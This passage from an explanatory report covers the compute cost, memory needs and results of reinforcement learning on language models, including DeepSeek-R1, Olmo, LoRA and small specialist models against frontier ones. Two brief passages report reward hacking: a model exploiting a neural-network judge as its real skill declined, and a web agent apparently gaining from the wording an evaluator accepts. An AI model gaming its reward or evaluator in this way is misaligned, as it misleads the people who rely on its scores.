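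|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 7 billion | 32 billion | 37 billion |
| Operations to generate | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to train | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
| Total operations | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10.9 × 10²¹ | 12.6 × 10²¹ |
| Memory for full training | 112 GB | 512 GB | 10.7 TB |
| Memory for 16-bit weights alone | 14 GB | 64 GB | 1.3 TB |

The two larger models need similar amounts of arithmetic because the biggest is sparse, running only part of its weights on each token.

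These counts are useful for comparing model sizes, but they predict the cost of a run poorly. DeepSeek's H800 chips can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed the run would have taken about 3,500 GPU-hours. It took 101,000, which means the chips ran at about 3.5% of their peak, or 7% if the answers were twice as long as assumed here. For Olmo's 32-billion-parameter run, the figure is about 1.4%. For pretraining, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes 40% of peak.

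Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that the first RL phase cost around $1 million. It assumed 65,536 answers per step and about 8,000 steps, which is roughly 100 times too many answers. Its estimate was only five times too high because it also assumed that the chips would work about as efficiently as in pretraining, which lowered the estimate and partly offset the first error.

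Training a smaller model with RL saves less time than its size suggests. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained several models with GRPO on the same eight H100 GPUs. Training took about 12 hours for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 38 for an 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model took about three times as long with 13 times the parameters.

### Memory and LoRA

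Memory requirements do make larger models harder to train. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, keeps two 4-byte running averages for every weight. Training also needs a precise 4-byte copy of each weight, a 2-byte working copy and a 2-byte gradient, for a total of 16 bytes per weight.

The training state of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, which just fits in a standard server of eight 80 GB GPUs, with little room left for generating answers. A 671-billion-parameter model needs 10.7 TB, or at least 135 such GPUs, before counting the memory for generating answers. Sparseness doesn't reduce this requirement, because the next token may use any of the weights. Thirty-two billion parameters probably came to look like a natural limit because it is about the largest size whose training state fits on one server.

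LoRA avoids most of this memory use. The fixed original weights need no gradients or running averages, and only the added weights take 16 bytes each, or 1.6 GB for a hundred million of them. The rest of the memory stores the model itself. A model with 671 billion parameters takes 1.3 TB at two bytes per weight, or 0.67 TB at one byte. The one-byte version fits on a single server of eight H200 GPUs, which have about 140 GB each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that LoRA also makes a separate reference copy unnecessary, since switching off the added weights gives back the original model.

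Keeping weights fixed reduces the other costs much less. The model must still generate every rollout in full. Training needs about 4 operations per parameter instead of 6, because the fixed weights need no gradients of their own, but training was already the smaller part of the cost.

### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to find how few parameters RL needs to train. Ordinary LoRA adds at least about 3 million weights to an 8-billion-parameter model. Their version, TinyLoRA, gives each layer a fixed set of random directions in which its weights can move, and trains only how far to move along each. Layers can share these distances, so it can train as few as one number for the whole model.

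In the paper's headline result, training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the school word problems of GSM8K. But elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from another group's evaluation, and lists 76.0% as the score of the 3-billion-parameter model. If 88.2% is the correct starting point, training added only three or four points.

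The averages over six mathematics tests are better evidence:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training only 196 parameters gave the first model 87% of the gain from training every weight. The second model had more to gain, and the same number of parameters gave it only 29%. Even training 100,000 gave it just 80%. So tiny updates can be enough, but it depends on how much the model has left to learn.

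Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few trainable parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a demonstration makes the model absorb every detail of the answer, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. They also found that larger models need smaller updates to get close to their best score, which is encouraging for using LoRA on very large models.

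Shrinking the update doesn't make the training run much cheaper. Ordinary LoRA had already cut the memory for updates to almost nothing, and the whole model must still generate every answer, even when the update is only 13 numbers. The benefit comes after training, when one server can hold a single copy of the model and many customers' updates, which weakens the Youtu-Agent Team's complaint that every tuned model needs its own deployment.

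### What documented runs cost

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025, but published one later that year in the supplementary material to a *Nature* article. Training R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, training R1 took the same GPUs about 80 hours, and creating data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total was $294,000. The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is misleading because that sum leaves out the preparatory experiments on a smaller model and pretraining, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $5.3 million.

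*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports a larger run. The Chinese developer MiniMax used 512 H800 GPUs for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700, to train a model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are used for each token. Answers could be up to 80,000 tokens long. To reduce the computation that long answers require, the model uses a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. At 100,000 tokens, the model needs about a quarter of the operations that R1 does.

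At the small end of the range, *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 32 A800 GPUs for about 15 days. The table lists these runs with those from *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the Olmo family and the other sources above. It also includes DeepScaleR, an open mathematics model whose cost appears in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

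| Run | Parameters (used per token) | GPU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that summarise their own reasoning | 4B | H100 | 15–18 |
| Qwen3-8B as an agent | 8B | H200 | 288 |
| Qwen 8B, shorter reasoning | 8B | H100 | 307 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | A100 | 3,800 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 7B | H100 | 10,046 |
| JustRL | 1.5B | A800 | 11,520 |
| ReTool, repeated by the Youtu-Agent Team | 32B | Not stated | 20,000 |
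| Olmo 3 Think | 32B | H100 | 96,561 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 | 671B (37B) | H800 | 142,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456B (45.9B) | H800 | 258,000 |

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* priced an H100 at $2.49 an hour in April 2026. At that price, the 8-billion-parameter run on H100s costs about $760, the smaller Olmo run $25,000 and the larger one $240,000. Both Olmo figures include a smaller stage of preference tuning.

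Model size explains little of the difference in training cost. JustRL took more GPU-hours than an Olmo model almost five times its size, though on slower chips. DeepSeek's model has 21 times as many parameters as the larger Olmo but took only about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours. The two 32-billion-parameter runs differ in GPU-hours by a factor of nearly five, and the gap in dollars is wider because the Youtu-Agent Team paid only $0.50 per GPU-hour for its $10,000 run.

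Cost also depends on how much RL developers choose to do. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 40 steps of RL that took 763 GPU-hours, after about 17,200 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning. After releasing Olmo 3, the Allen Institute continued its best 32-billion-parameter RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $280,000 at the same price.

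Developers of models near a trillion parameters have mostly not published their GPU-hours, so whether their costs resemble DeepSeek's is a guess. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), trained partly with RL, is about that size and uses around 32 billion parameters per token. Each token should take about as much arithmetic as in a dense 32-billion-parameter model, but training all its parameters with Adam would need 16 TB of memory.

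These costs cover only the final runs, and the experiments before them can cost far more. Morrison et al. found that development (trial settings, failed runs and comparisons) took 91–93% of the RL compute for Olmo 3, or ten to thirteen dollars for every dollar spent on the final run. A team that reuses a published recipe can avoid much of this. For example, He et al. used identical settings on two different models, and both runs worked.

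### Who still faces the 32-billion limit

Companies that can rent 512 GPUs for a few weeks have had no such limit since at least January 2025. Sparse models did the most to raise that limit, by separating a model's size from the work it does per token. MiniMax has since gone further with M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion per token, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Each token therefore needs less than a third of the arithmetic it would in a dense 32-billion-parameter model. Continuous batching and in-flight updates also helped, mainly by cutting the time GPUs spend waiting.

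A small team can now get around the limit with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments appear in the previous section, used it for RL on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. A small team doesn't need its own server, because hosted services keep large open models loaded and run LoRA training on them. The customer supplies the questions and the rewards. One such service is Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025.

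A university group training every weight on its own machines is in practice limited to models smaller than 32 billion parameters. At that size, the training state takes up almost all the memory of a full server, and most of the academic runs above used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model and wrote that state-of-the-art results require "industrial-scale compute".

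In November 2026, Lambert thought that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023. Developers now train a separate specialist for each domain with its own RL, then distil them all into one model. They use language models as graders and tasks that last an hour or more. LoRA has made it cheap to run RL on a large model for one narrow task, but reproducing everything OpenAI or DeepSeek does to a model before release has become much more expensive, and lifting the 32-billion-parameter limit doesn't change that.

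### When a small tuned model pays for itself

Even cheap training has to earn its cost back. *ML-Agent* (2025) gives the usual formula:

break-even number of queries = cost of training ÷ saving per query

Preparing the 7-billion-parameter model cost $323. RL accounted for $29 of that, and most of the rest paid for example runs by a stronger model. The trained model typically breaks even after a few thousand tasks, which implies that it saves around ten cents per task.

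Training saves much less per problem in the Youtu-Agent Team's mathematics example. Four GPUs at $0.50 an hour each ran the tuned 32-billion-parameter model on about 400 problems an hour, or $0.005 per problem. DeepSeek's API cost about $0.02 per problem. At a saving of $0.015 per problem, the $10,000 spent on training is recovered after about 667,000 problems.

That result depends heavily on the price of a GPU. If the same GPUs cost $2.49 an hour, serving the small model would cost $0.025 per problem, more than the API, and no number of queries would recover the cost of training. This overstates the costs if the team's cheap GPUs were slower than an H100. If an H100 does three times as much work per hour, training costs $16,600, serving costs $0.0083 per problem, and break-even comes at about 1.4 million problems. If the API price then halved to $0.01, break-even would rise to almost 10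 million problems.

These figures also assume that the GPUs are always busy. A buyer who rents four H100s all month pays about $7,200 whether or not anyone asks a question. With the API still at $0.02, the table shows how much the buyer has gained or lost by the time a better general model replaces both options:

| Problems per month | Replaced after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
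| 100,000 | −$32,100 | −$47,600 | −$78,700 |
| 400,000 | −$14,100 | −$11,600 | −$6,700 |
| 600,000 | −$2,100 | +$12,400 | +$41,300 |
| 800,000 | +$9,900 | +$36,400 | +$89,300 |

Below about 360,000 problems a month, the small model loses money however long it stays in use. At 800,000, close to the most that four GPUs could handle, it pays for itself in under two months. But if experiments cost ten times as much as the final run, as they roughly did for Olmo, it takes almost 21 months to do so, and a better model will probably come out before then.

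If a shared service charged for the small model by the query, the buyer would not pay monthly rent. At $0.0083 per problem, a buyer with 100,000 problems a month would break even, but only after 14 months. A real service would charge more than that to make a profit.

This assumes the two models do the job equally well. In the Youtu-Agent Team's own tests, the frozen model scored higher, so that buyer would pay for RL and get worse answers. The case for the small model is stronger where RL makes it as good as the large one and the volume is high and steady.

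## Small RL-trained models against larger models used as they are

After RL, a small model sometimes gives much better answers than a large one used as it is. In one of the tests below, an RL-trained model beat an unmodified model 24 times its size, while in another, an RL-trained model did slightly worse than an unmodified one three times its size. The result seems to depend mainly on how poorly the larger model suited the task.

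### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters, and it often ignored what a prompt asked for. When a prompt in French requested a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this in three steps:

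1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Proximal Policy Optimization trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so the reward was only a prediction of what people would like.

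The resulting model, InstructGPT, came in three sizes. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 135 times as many. They still did when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

The training took little compute compared with pretraining. The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter version, and the smallest model must have needed far less. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

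| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RL | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' prompts, this kind of training was a more cost-effective investment than a larger model.

The result is weaker evidence for RL than its fame suggests. People liked GPT-3's answers more when it was given a good prompt, more still after supervised fine-tuning, and most after RL. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out ideas. At 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the version with RL to the one with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. But supervised fine-tuning had already produced a large improvement with a twelfth of the compute that RL used.

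OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out with prompts. If that's right, the small model did better because it followed instructions better, even though it contained much less knowledge. A buyer today can't expect the same improvement for the money, because the frozen models on sale have already had this training.

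### Larger models from the same family

More recent tests use a larger model that can already follow instructions, which is harder to beat. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on ten kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or measuring water with jugs, and separately on six kinds of algebra. Each run had 500 updates and 1.28 million answers, and runs of this length took about 15 hours on eight B200 GPUs. The test questions were new but came from the same generators as the training questions. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

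| Model | Algorithmic puzzles | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 17.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.3 | 66.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7 | 94.8 |

RL improved performance here much more than using a model with eight times the parameters did, and it took the small model past one of the two frontier models. However, every model had to finish within 1,024 tokens. The small model had learned to do this during RL, which used the same limit. The others had no such training, and reasoning models often write far more than that.

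On jug puzzles, the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 0% and a trained version got about half right, but part of that gain came from learning when to stop. For example, one puzzle asks for exactly 3 litres using jugs of 10, 11 and 11 litres. The untrained model found the shortest solution, began checking it again, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. After training, it found the same solution and stopped.

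The picture puzzles had four options, so guessing would get about 25%, but both frontier models scored lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 10.5% and 19.9% on the three sets, and GPT-5.5 between 0.8% and 8.6%, probably because they usually hit the limit before answering. Luo and colleagues also found that their trained 7-billion-parameter vision model beat both, but GPT-5.5 scored so far below chance that the test wasn't measuring its ability to solve puzzles.

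The limit therefore handicaps every untrained model in the table, including the small one. For a buyer who needs short, fast answers, the comparison is still fair, and even favors Qwen3-32B, which uses eight times as much compute per token. For anyone willing to wait, it probably exaggerates what RL achieved, and measuring by how much would require a rerun with a longer limit. RL also barely helped on some puzzles. Accuracy on matrix rotation rose from 33.2% to 97.6%, but accuracy on decoding a Caesar cipher reached only 5.8%, and the model never solved a cryptarithm, in which letters stand for digits in a sum.

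In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on two simple games with a version of GRPO. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the player crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in it and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. The trained model averaged 0.57 points with at most 200 tokens per move, while Qwen2.5-72B, without this training, averaged 0.38 with up to 4,096.

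The paper reports these results as 0.57 ± 0.12 for the trained model and 0.38 ± 0.48 for Qwen2.5-72B. The spread of 0.48 is almost exactly what is expected from single games that score either 0 or 1, so it doesn't rule out a real difference between the averages. Qwen2.5-72B played 1,000 games, so its average is accurate to about 0.015. The trained model's average is less certain because each of its eight training runs played only 50 games, but the gap is probably real. Qwen2.5-72B may be a weak baseline, though, as it also did surprisingly badly in the Youtu-Agent Team's mathematics tests.

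On Snake, the small trained models scored lower on average than Qwen2.5-72B, −1.49 against −1.26. The player gains one point for each apple and loses three for a collision. The best of the eight runs reached 0.45, so the method can work, but someone who pays for only one run can't count on getting a good model.

Neither of these studies trained the larger models. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 with the same GRPO recipe. Each model played a seller who had to agree with a buyer on 7 to 10 terms, such as the price of a car and its accessories. The score runs from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and failing to reach a deal scores −0.3. Each seller negotiated 1,152 times with two frontier models that were not used in its training.

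| Parameters | Untrained score | Gain at the shared learning rate | Gain at triple that rate | Score at triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.42 | +0.001 | +0.037 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.43 | +0.023 | +0.089 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.53 | +0.063 | +0.076 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.54 | +0.078 | +0.080 | 0.623 |

With the same learning rate for every size, the gain rises from zero for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. Tripling the rate mostly removes this pattern, so the first result doesn't show that small models can't learn to negotiate. At the higher rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gains the most, even though these runs were only about half as long.

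Neither column cleanly measures the effect of model size. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once per setting. The two smallest models have a different architecture from the rest, and the larger ones used more compute over the same number of steps. The researchers sensibly did not fit a scaling law.

At the better learning rate, RL improved a model about as much as moving up to the next size. The trained 2.3-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 4.5-billion one, and the trained 12-billion model beat the untrained 31-billion one. The trained 4.5-billion model came just short of the untrained 12-billion one. RL therefore made up for a two- to threefold difference in size, much less than in Frozen Lake, but it can still save money. The 12-billion seller runs on one 48 GB GPU, while the 31-billion one needed four in these tests. Anyone who can afford to run the largest model would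 still do better to train it, because it scored highest after training at both learning rates.

### Frontier models on agent tasks

An agent takes many actions in a row, such as clicking through a website, and must use a format the software accepts. In *WebAgent-R1* (2025), researchers from the University of Virginia, Amazon and Georgia Tech trained open models to use websites. Training raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 8.5% to 44.8% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of shopping, discussion, software-development and map sites. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 6.1% to 33.9%. The researchers reported beating OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model. They trained the models with behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation of successful examples, before applying RL. They found this first step important, so RL accounts for only part of the improvement, as with InstructGPT.

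Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL without imitation in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They tested on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python code to operate simulated everyday apps, often over dozens of turns, and a program checks the apps' final state. RL raised Qwen3-14B's score by more than 50 points, to 86.9% on the normal test and 67.6% on the harder one. That put it first on the public leaderboard in February 2026, above systems built around frozen frontier models. The systems use different software and sampling methods, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The trained model also had more turns available in the test than in training.

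Earlier teams had found that the hardest AppWorld tasks harmed training, and some dropped them. Pu and colleagues attribute the harm to small groups of attempts per task, because the attempts at a hard task then usually all fail. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, going from 8 attempts to 32 raises the share of groups with mixed results from 34% to 81%. They used larger groups and kept both the hard tasks and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. Some reports that RL has stopped helping small agents may therefore reflect too few attempts per task. The same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by 16.6 points, but that gain alone doesn't put a 9-billion-parameter model ahead of frontier models.

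The potential savings are large. Dilkes and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which an agent built on GPT-4o cost $0.70 per AppWorld task and succeeded less than half the time. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on a single GPU. But frontier models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so the $0.70 figure isn't a fair comparison for a model from 2026.

A small model does less well when no program can check the result. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find and use tools across 28 servers. The tasks had many acceptable solutions, so a language model graded each attempt against criteria written for that task. The agent came close to the performance of frontier agents but did not exceed it. The researchers had also chosen training tasks to suit the agent. Of more than 1,000, they kept the 304 on which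 a trillion-parameter model had done reasonably well, partly because many of the others were too hard for a small model.

When a small RL-trained model beats a frontier model, RL may not be the reason. In the negotiation study, the 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.601 after training, against 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but it was already level with both before training, at 0.525. Anyone who reports such a win should also give the small model's score before RL.

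### How long a lead lasts

The developer of a large model can usually copy whatever made a small one better. OpenAI, for example, had given its 175-billion-parameter model the same training as InstructGPT's small model, so the small model was no better than the best available system even when the paper came out. By January 2022, the InstructGPT models were the default for OpenAI's customers.

Small RL-trained models have also led only briefly in competition mathematics. By October 2025, the frozen DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus outperformed all four RL-tuned 32-billion-parameter systems in the Youtu-Agent Team's comparison. In Luo and colleagues' tests on algorithmic puzzles and algebra, GPT-5.5 outperformed the specialist from the start, despite the token limit.

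Web navigation looks different. The trained Llama model in *WebAgent-R1* scored 44.8% on 165 tasks, which corresponds to 74 tasks passed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks 17 months later, and the automatic evaluator passed it on 43 to 51. GPT-5.5 had software that kept notes on its progress and, in half of the set-ups, written guides to the sites.

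These results are weak evidence that a frontier model had still not caught up with an 8-billion-parameter specialist after almost a year and a half, because the two models used different software and Gan and colleagues stopped GPT-5.5 after 15 or 25 actions. In one set-up, GPT-5.5's score fell from 49 tasks to 43 when it was allowed 25 actions instead of 15, which suggests that something other than the model's ability was limiting its score. Its failures included scrolling up and down in loops and sending actions in an invalid format, both of which better software might fix.

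The evaluator also scored GPT-5.5 too low. When people reviewed the attempts marked as failures, they found 9 to 14 in each set-up that had succeeded. Often the evaluator had rejected a correct answer over its wording. Including these successes raises GPT-5.5's total to 57 to 63 tasks. A similar review might raise the trained model's score too, but probably by less, since RL rewards a model for giving answers in the form that the evaluator accepts. If so, some of the trained model's lead came from learning which wording the evaluator accepts.

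Pu and colleagues' lead on AppWorld is harder to judge because the ranking dates from February 2026 and newer general models have come out since.

These few cases suggest that a small RL-trained model keeps its lead until the developers of general models train on the same kind of task. Those developers put a lot of effort into mathematics and code, so a specialist model in either may stay ahead for only months. They have less reason to train on one company's internal software, so a specialist there could keep its lead for much longer. A buyer considering RL should therefore ask whether OpenAI or Anthropic would want to train on the task anyway.

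### What a small model learns, and what it loses

RL made up for the largest differences in model size on tasks with requirements that the larger model hadn't been trained to meet. GPT-3 hadn't been trained to answer the question it was given, and Qwen3-32B hadn't been trained to finish a puzzle in 1,024 tokens. A website agent has to learn an unusual set of commands. Negotiation in ordinary English is much closer to what language models are already trained on, and RL made up for a much smaller difference in size there.

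RL often fixes such problems by teaching a simple habit. The puzzle solver learned to stop checking. At the higher learning rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller learned to open with specific terms, which it did in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%. Those terms strongly favoured the seller, and negotiators tend to settle near the first offer. Tabacof and Joglekar don't know whether this habit caused the gain, since they didn't test an untrained seller with a fixed opening offer. That experiment would cost little. If a line in the prompt could produce the same habit, someone using a frozen model could get most of the benefit without RL.

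A narrow task with a reliable score also suits RL because the model can practise exactly what the test measures. But if the task is narrow enough, a specialised network can do better than a language model. On Snake, Dilkes and colleagues also trained a Deep Q-Network, a small neural network that learns a game from its rewards and has no knowledge of language. It averaged 4.58, ten times the score of the best trained language model. RL on a small language model makes most sense for tasks that need some general knowledge, but no more than a small model has.

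The skills mostly didn't transfer. Training on Frozen Lake left scores on Snake almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues found that the weight changes needed for algorithmic puzzles were essentially unrelated to those needed for algebra, so practising one would probably do little for the other. The trained negotiators also did worse outside their training subjects. On used-car sales, which the researchers left out of training, only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero, although the test was too small to rule out modest gains in the others.

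Training sometimes made a model worse at tasks it could already do. InstructGPT's RL lowered its scores on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the RL updates, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Luo and colleagues found less damage when they trained on related tasks in sequence, with later tasks lowering scores on earlier ones by only about 2.5 points on average.

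RL with too high a learning rate can also produce a skill that works mainly against familiar opponents. When Tabacof and Joglekar raised the smallest seller's learning rate tenfold, its average score went up, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers it had trained with. There was also a second problem that, like the first, can't be seen from the average score alone: in 92% of its turns, the seller's messages to the buyer contained stray fragments of code.

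Dilkes and colleagues tested their Snake players on a version of the game in which eating an apple loses a point, and they stated this rule in the prompt. The player that had done best at ordinary Snake kept eating the apples and scored considerably worse than the model had before training.

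## DeepSeek-R1: the same training on small and large base models

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that RL alone could teach a 671-billion-parameter base model to reason through hard mathematics. The same kind of training produced much weaker results on a 32-billion-parameter model. The small model did far better when it was trained on the large one's answers, and DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from RL. Later work mostly supports starting with distillation, but RL can also help small models and has since improved some with as few as half a billion parameters.

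### R1-Zero

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning before RL. For a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that step and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags. The model received one verifiable reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models can learn to exploit one. In a separate run with such a judge, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

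*DeepSeek-R1* originally reported that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised version gives the final score as 77.9%, or 86.7% when using the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length, and both the score and answer length jumped, so some of the late improvement came from using more inference compute.

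The improvement was largest on hard questions. On the three easiest levels of the MATH problems, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model as R1-Zero, using supervised fine-tuning and less RL. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about half of R1-Zero's score. Model size can't explain that difference, but answer length may explain part of it. On 366 competition problems, R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely raised GPT-4o's score, so extra tokens alone weren't enough to match R1, at least for GPT-4o.

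R1-Zero didn't improve at everything. It fixed 43.2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3, and scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, against V3's 86.1%. It also mixed languages in its reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with RL, doing each twice. The AIME scores after the four stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The final model gained less than two points over R1-Zero on AIME, but its instruction-following score rose to 83.3%.

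### Which models responded to RL

DeepSeek had tried smaller models first. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives the outcomes:

| Model | Type | Result of RL on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Dense | No meaningful improvement |
| 16B | Sparse | No meaningful improvement |
| 32B | Dense | Substantial improvement |
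| 230B | Sparse | Substantial improvement |
| 671B | Sparse | Substantial improvement |

As the two smallest models wrote longer answers, they tended to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason better. DeepSeek advised other researchers to use sufficiently large models when testing RL from scratch.

A weak model also has trouble getting started, because its groups often contain only wrong answers. At a 1% success rate, about 85% of DeepSeek's groups of 16 would have no correct answer, compared with about 7% at a success rate of 15.6%. The base model therefore needs some chance of success on the training questions before RL can improve it much.

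More parameters can give it that chance, and so can more pretraining on mathematics. RL clearly succeeded on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics with as many parameters as the dense one that had failed. After DeepSeek trained it for about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Qwen's developer had tuned to follow instructions.

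The failures are weak evidence for a minimum size between 16 and 32 billion parameters, because DeepSeek gave no scores for them and they came early in the project, when its methods may have been worse. The models also differed in their pretraining, a factor that experiments with chess models vary more directly.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so RL might only have brought out reasoning that the model had already read. Qwen2-Math-7B was also used to check this. It came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it can't have learned from o1's answers. RL still improved it a lot, although its final score was far below R1-Zero's.

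### RL against distillation on Qwen2.5-32B

DeepSeek next tested whether RL could bring a small model up to R1's level. It ran RL on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps, using questions in mathematics, programming and science. Separately, it distilled R1 into the same base model through supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any RL. The table also includes a smaller distilled model and two of DeepSeek's own models. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

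| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained model on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. With a majority vote over 64 answers, the RL-trained model reached 60.0% on AIME, still well below the distilled model's single-attempt score. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 32-billion-parameter model with RL on both mathematics tests, though not on science or programming.

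Distillation probably also took much less compute, not counting the compute used for the teacher. During RL, the 32-billion-parameter model generated more than 5 million answers, at 512 per step. During distillation, it trained on 800,000 finished examples two or three times and skipped generating answers, which is usually the step that uses the most compute in RL.

DeepSeek concluded that small models that rely on RL need enormous amounts of compute and may still do worse than distilled ones. It also concluded that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs, because distillation needs a better model to copy.

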